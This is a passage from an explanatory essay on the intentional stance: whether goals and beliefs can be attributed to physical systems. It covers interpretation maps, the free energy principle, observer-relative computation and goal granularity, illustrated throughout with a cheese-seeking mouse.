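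output(state) = best action for belief(state).

The rewards and hidden states belong to the interpretation and need not exist physically.

We can apply this to the mouse that remembers only the latest smell and always tips the cup on that side. Suppose the observer's model is that the cheese moves at random before each smell. After a smell from the right, different interpretations give these results:

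| How often the mouse thinks the smell is correct | What earns a reward | Probability it gives to cheese on the right | Best cup | Fits the mouse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | Tipping the cup with cheese | 0.75 | Right | Yes |
| 60 per cent | Tipping the cup with cheese | 0.60 | Right | Yes |
| 25 per cent | Tipping the empty cup | 0.25 | Right | Yes |
| 25 per cent | Tipping the cup with cheese | 0.25 | Left | No |
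| 75 per cent | Tipping the empty cup | 0.75 | Left | No |

A tester gets a definite answer by specifying both the reward and the system's model of the world. If the tester specifies only the reward, a mouse that wants cheese could pass or fail depending on how much we assume it trusts its sense of smell.

The result also doesn't depend on how the world actually is. If the cheese really stays put and there is no fan, the forgetful mouse gets it 75 per cent of the time, while a mouse that followed the majority of nine smells would get it 95 per cent of the time. The forgetful mouse can still be interpreted as optimally seeking cheese that moves at random. An interpretation can even attribute actions to a machine that has no outputs, although those actions would affect only the imagined world.

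To show that their definition has non-trivial examples, Biehl and Virgo build a machine from a published solution to a problem with two hidden states. The machine's physical state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability it assigns to hidden state 1, and its updates obey Bayes' rule. However, when the machine is certain of hidden state 1, the printed rule for choosing actions makes it take action 2, which earns nothing, instead of action 1, which earns 4. Action 2 leads to higher expected rewards later, but not by enough to make up the difference. The printed rule therefore probably swaps the two actions, an error in this example that would not affect the definition.

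Biehl and Virgo ask only whether an interpretation is consistent, whereas the comparison of agents with devices in an earlier section tests which description predicts better. Their approach therefore gives a yes or no answer, with no measure of degree. It also requires complete knowledge of how the system physically works, which they admit is a strong assumption.

### Using outward behaviour only

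McGregor and colleagues describe a system only by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, not by its physical states. Two mice that behave identically therefore get the same interpretations, even if one keeps a count of smells that it never uses. The observer attributes to the system an imagined environment in which "success" may occur at any step, possibly without the system detecting it. An attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment.

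The attribution has to change as the system acts and observes. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system's behaviour is optimal for an attributed environment, its remaining behaviour is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update uses Bayes' rule to condition on the system's action, its observation and the assumption that success has not yet occurred, even if it has.

The extra assumption is needed because only one success counts. Suppose a lost hiker has to get one distress call through. She has called on channel A, which had a 90 per cent chance of working, but her radio gives no confirmation. If A worked, it will work again, and if it did not, only channel B will work. An observer who updated her beliefs in the ordinary way might expect her to use A again, since she is still 90 per cent sure it works. But another call on A can get through only if the first one did,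 whereas a call on B raises the chance of rescue from 90 to 100 per cent. She should therefore act as if the first call had failed. Alternatively, ordinary updating works if the observer redefines the goal so that only the first success counts.

This link between one step and the next can fail when a system's abilities are limited. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. In a simple form of the puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Once he has passed the first exit, turning off would certainly succeed, but he still tosses a coin. His strategy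 was the best available when he set out, given his lack of memory, but it isn't the best for the updated problem.

The result does hold for limited systems if the limits allow a system to switch from any permitted policy to any other partway through. This condition fails for a driver without a memory, who cannot switch from "drive on" to "turn off" after the first exit because he does not know that he has passed it.

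Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some attributed environment if and only if it is deterministic. In one such environment, any departure from that behaviour makes success permanently impossible. So even a tester who names the objective in advance can still make it fit the behaviour by choosing suitable beliefs. For example, any deterministic mouse is optimal for getting cheese if we suppose it believes that cheese will appear only if it makes exactly the moves it makes. The tester therefore has to limit the beliefs as well as the objective, for instance to beliefs that the mouse's past observations could have produced.

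McGregor and colleagues think their result calls into question whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle. The result shows that agents are not a special class of behaviours. But comparing predictions can still favour one description over another if long, contrived goals are given little prior weight. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine which attributions are more natural or useful, and suspect that the answer involves limits on a system's abilities.

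### The free energy principle

According to the free energy principle, developed by neuroscientist Karl Friston, a broad class of physical systems behave as if they were performing approximate Bayesian inference about their surroundings. "Free energy" here measures how poorly a belief fits the evidence. For given evidence, it is lowest when the belief matches the Bayesian posterior. McGregor and colleagues consider every permissible attribution, but they say that work on this principle tends to look for a single privileged one.

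Virgo and colleagues reconstruct the theory's interpretation map. The theory divides a system and its surroundings into internal states, external states and a "Markov blanket" of states between them. It also assumes that the whole has a stationary distribution, meaning that the long-run share of time spent in each combination of states is fixed. To build the map, one finds the average internal and external states that go with each state of the blanket's sensors. Pairing these averages assigns each internal state a belief about the outside.

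Even a stone can have a map of this kind. Suppose the air temperature drifts at random around an average, the stone's surface follows the air, and its core follows the surface, all at the same rate and with random disturbances of the same size. On average, when the surface is 6 degrees warmer than usual, the air is 2 degrees warmer than usual and the core is 3.5 degrees warmer than usual. Under the map, a core that is 3.5 degrees warmer than usual therefore counts as a belief that the air is probably about 2 degrees warmer than usual.

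Versions of the theory differ on what counts as a blanket. According to Virgo and colleagues, Friston's 2019 account requires external and internal states to affect each other only through the blanket. A 2021 account, *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, instead requires them to be statistically independent given the blanket's state. The stone meets the 2019 condition because the air touches only its surface, but it fails the 2021 condition because the core's temperature also depends on earlier surface temperatures, which contain further information about the air.

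*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) challenged the theory's mathematics. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) cites an earlier version of the critique that dealt with Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it*. Friston and Parr also gave feedback on a draft of the critique. Virgo and colleagues, who include Biehl, cite both 2020 papers when they say that the 2019 account has known issues.

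They also cite Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), who argue in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that, for many physical systems, the principle as usually written is uninformative about behaviour over time. The usual version uses probabilities of states, which leave out the order in which states occur. For example, a mouse that runs clockwise round a ring of squares spends the same share of its time on each square as one that runs anticlockwise, although the two visit the squares in opposite orders.

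Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replies that the derivations he examines are largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He accepts that the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. Path probabilities would distinguish the two mice, but the conjecture doesn't establish that the principle holds for them. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), another reply, discusses an ambiguity that Aguilera and colleagues found in how the theory describes the motion of a system's most probable state, and argues that they misinterpreted free energy and surprisal, a measure of how improbable a state is.

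Even if the mathematics is sound, the principle offers little help with the matching problem. If every system that meets certain conditions behaves as if it were minimising free energy, the fact that a mouse does so is no evidence that it is seeking cheese. The usual version also takes its model from the system's actual environment and, as Biehl and Virgo point out, the model therefore cannot differ from that environment. This version cannot describe a mouse that is mistaken about the fan. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the idea might still help in choosing between interpretations, by favouring the one whose model is closest to the real environment.

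### When a physical system computes

What a physical system computes also depends on how an observer interprets it. The observer needs a decoding map from the system's physical variables to logical ones, and a different map can give a different computation. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), which connects interpretation maps to a principle of control theory, describes asking whether a system computes something as similar in spirit to asking whether it has beliefs and goals.

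Suppose an electronic gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, but it computes OR if the labels are swapped, because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Similarly, a mouse that trusts its nose and wants cheese behaves like a mouse that distrusts its nose and wants to avoid cheese. In both cases, two changes to the interpretation cancel out, leaving the physical behaviour the same.

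*What does it mean for a system to compute?* argues that some natural systems can count as performing infinitely many computations, because they can imitate a universal computer, which can run any program supplied along with its data. An observer can choose any program, consider only the starting states that contain it, and treat the rest of each state as the input. Under that map, the system computes whatever the chosen program does.

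A digital computer's engineer chooses its decoding map before the machine runs. Nobody chose one for a cell or an ant colony, so a scientist has to infer or impose one. But the physical facts still rule out some interpretations. For example, the gate above can never compute "exactly one input is 1", even if we choose separately for each wire whether high voltage means 1 or 0. That function gives 1 for two of the four possible pairs of inputs, while every relabelling of the gate gives 1 for either one pair or three.

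### How finely to describe a goal

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) states that the observer, not the system, chooses the interpretation map. Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness is an objective measure, say that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

Rajcic and Søgaard support their view with the problem of granularity, or how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, one ingredient of cheese, or not to be hungry. It may want the cheese now or be willing to wait. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one could, in general, distinguish a goal described by a list of conditions from the same goal with one more condition. Ten optional conditions give 1,024 versions of the goal.

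Experiments can settle some of these questions. If the tester replaces the cheese with another piece and the mouse still goes for it, the mouse did not want only the original piece. Ten well-chosen trials might distinguish all 1,024 versions, provided the mouse behaves reliably and the tester has thought of all ten conditions. But the trials always leave other conditions unvaried. This limits how precisely a tester can state the goal, but it does not show that the broader description is wrong. A tester who only needs to know where the mouse will run in mazes containing ordinary cheese can ignore the differences between versions of the goal that predict the same route in all those mazes.

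Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a system has to represent its goal internally. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. They cite research that found that brain activity in mice tracked progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. This counts against tests that require an internal representation of the goal, but not against tests of whether the goal predicts behaviour.

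Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defends a kind of realism about such predictions. It argues that a pattern is real if it allows someone to describe or predict the data more efficiently than listing them in full, even if people notice the pattern only when they adopt a particular stance. For instance, over many mazes, naming the square with the cheese and supplying a path-finding program takes far fewer bits than listing the mouse's moves. An observer can choose whether to look for this saving, but it doesn't exist if the mouse chooses each move at random.

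Rajcic and Søgaard could accept all of this, since they do not deny that attributing goals helps with prediction, and they are open to using the measures as heuristics. They differ from Dennett mainly in taking successful prediction as evidence that a model fits, rather than as evidence of something real in the behaviour. Dennett's criterion does not select a single goal either, because "wants cheese and trusts its nose" and "avoids cheese and distrusts its nose" describe the mouse's choices equally efficiently.

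A tester can try to distinguish those two descriptions by replacing the cups with glass ones. The mouse can then see the cheese, so whatever it believes about its sense of smell, it should tip the cup with the cheese if it wants cheese and the other cup if it avoids cheese. An observer could still defend the description that failed by supposing that the mouse distrusts its eyes too, but would have to add another mistaken belief for every new source of information the tester provides.
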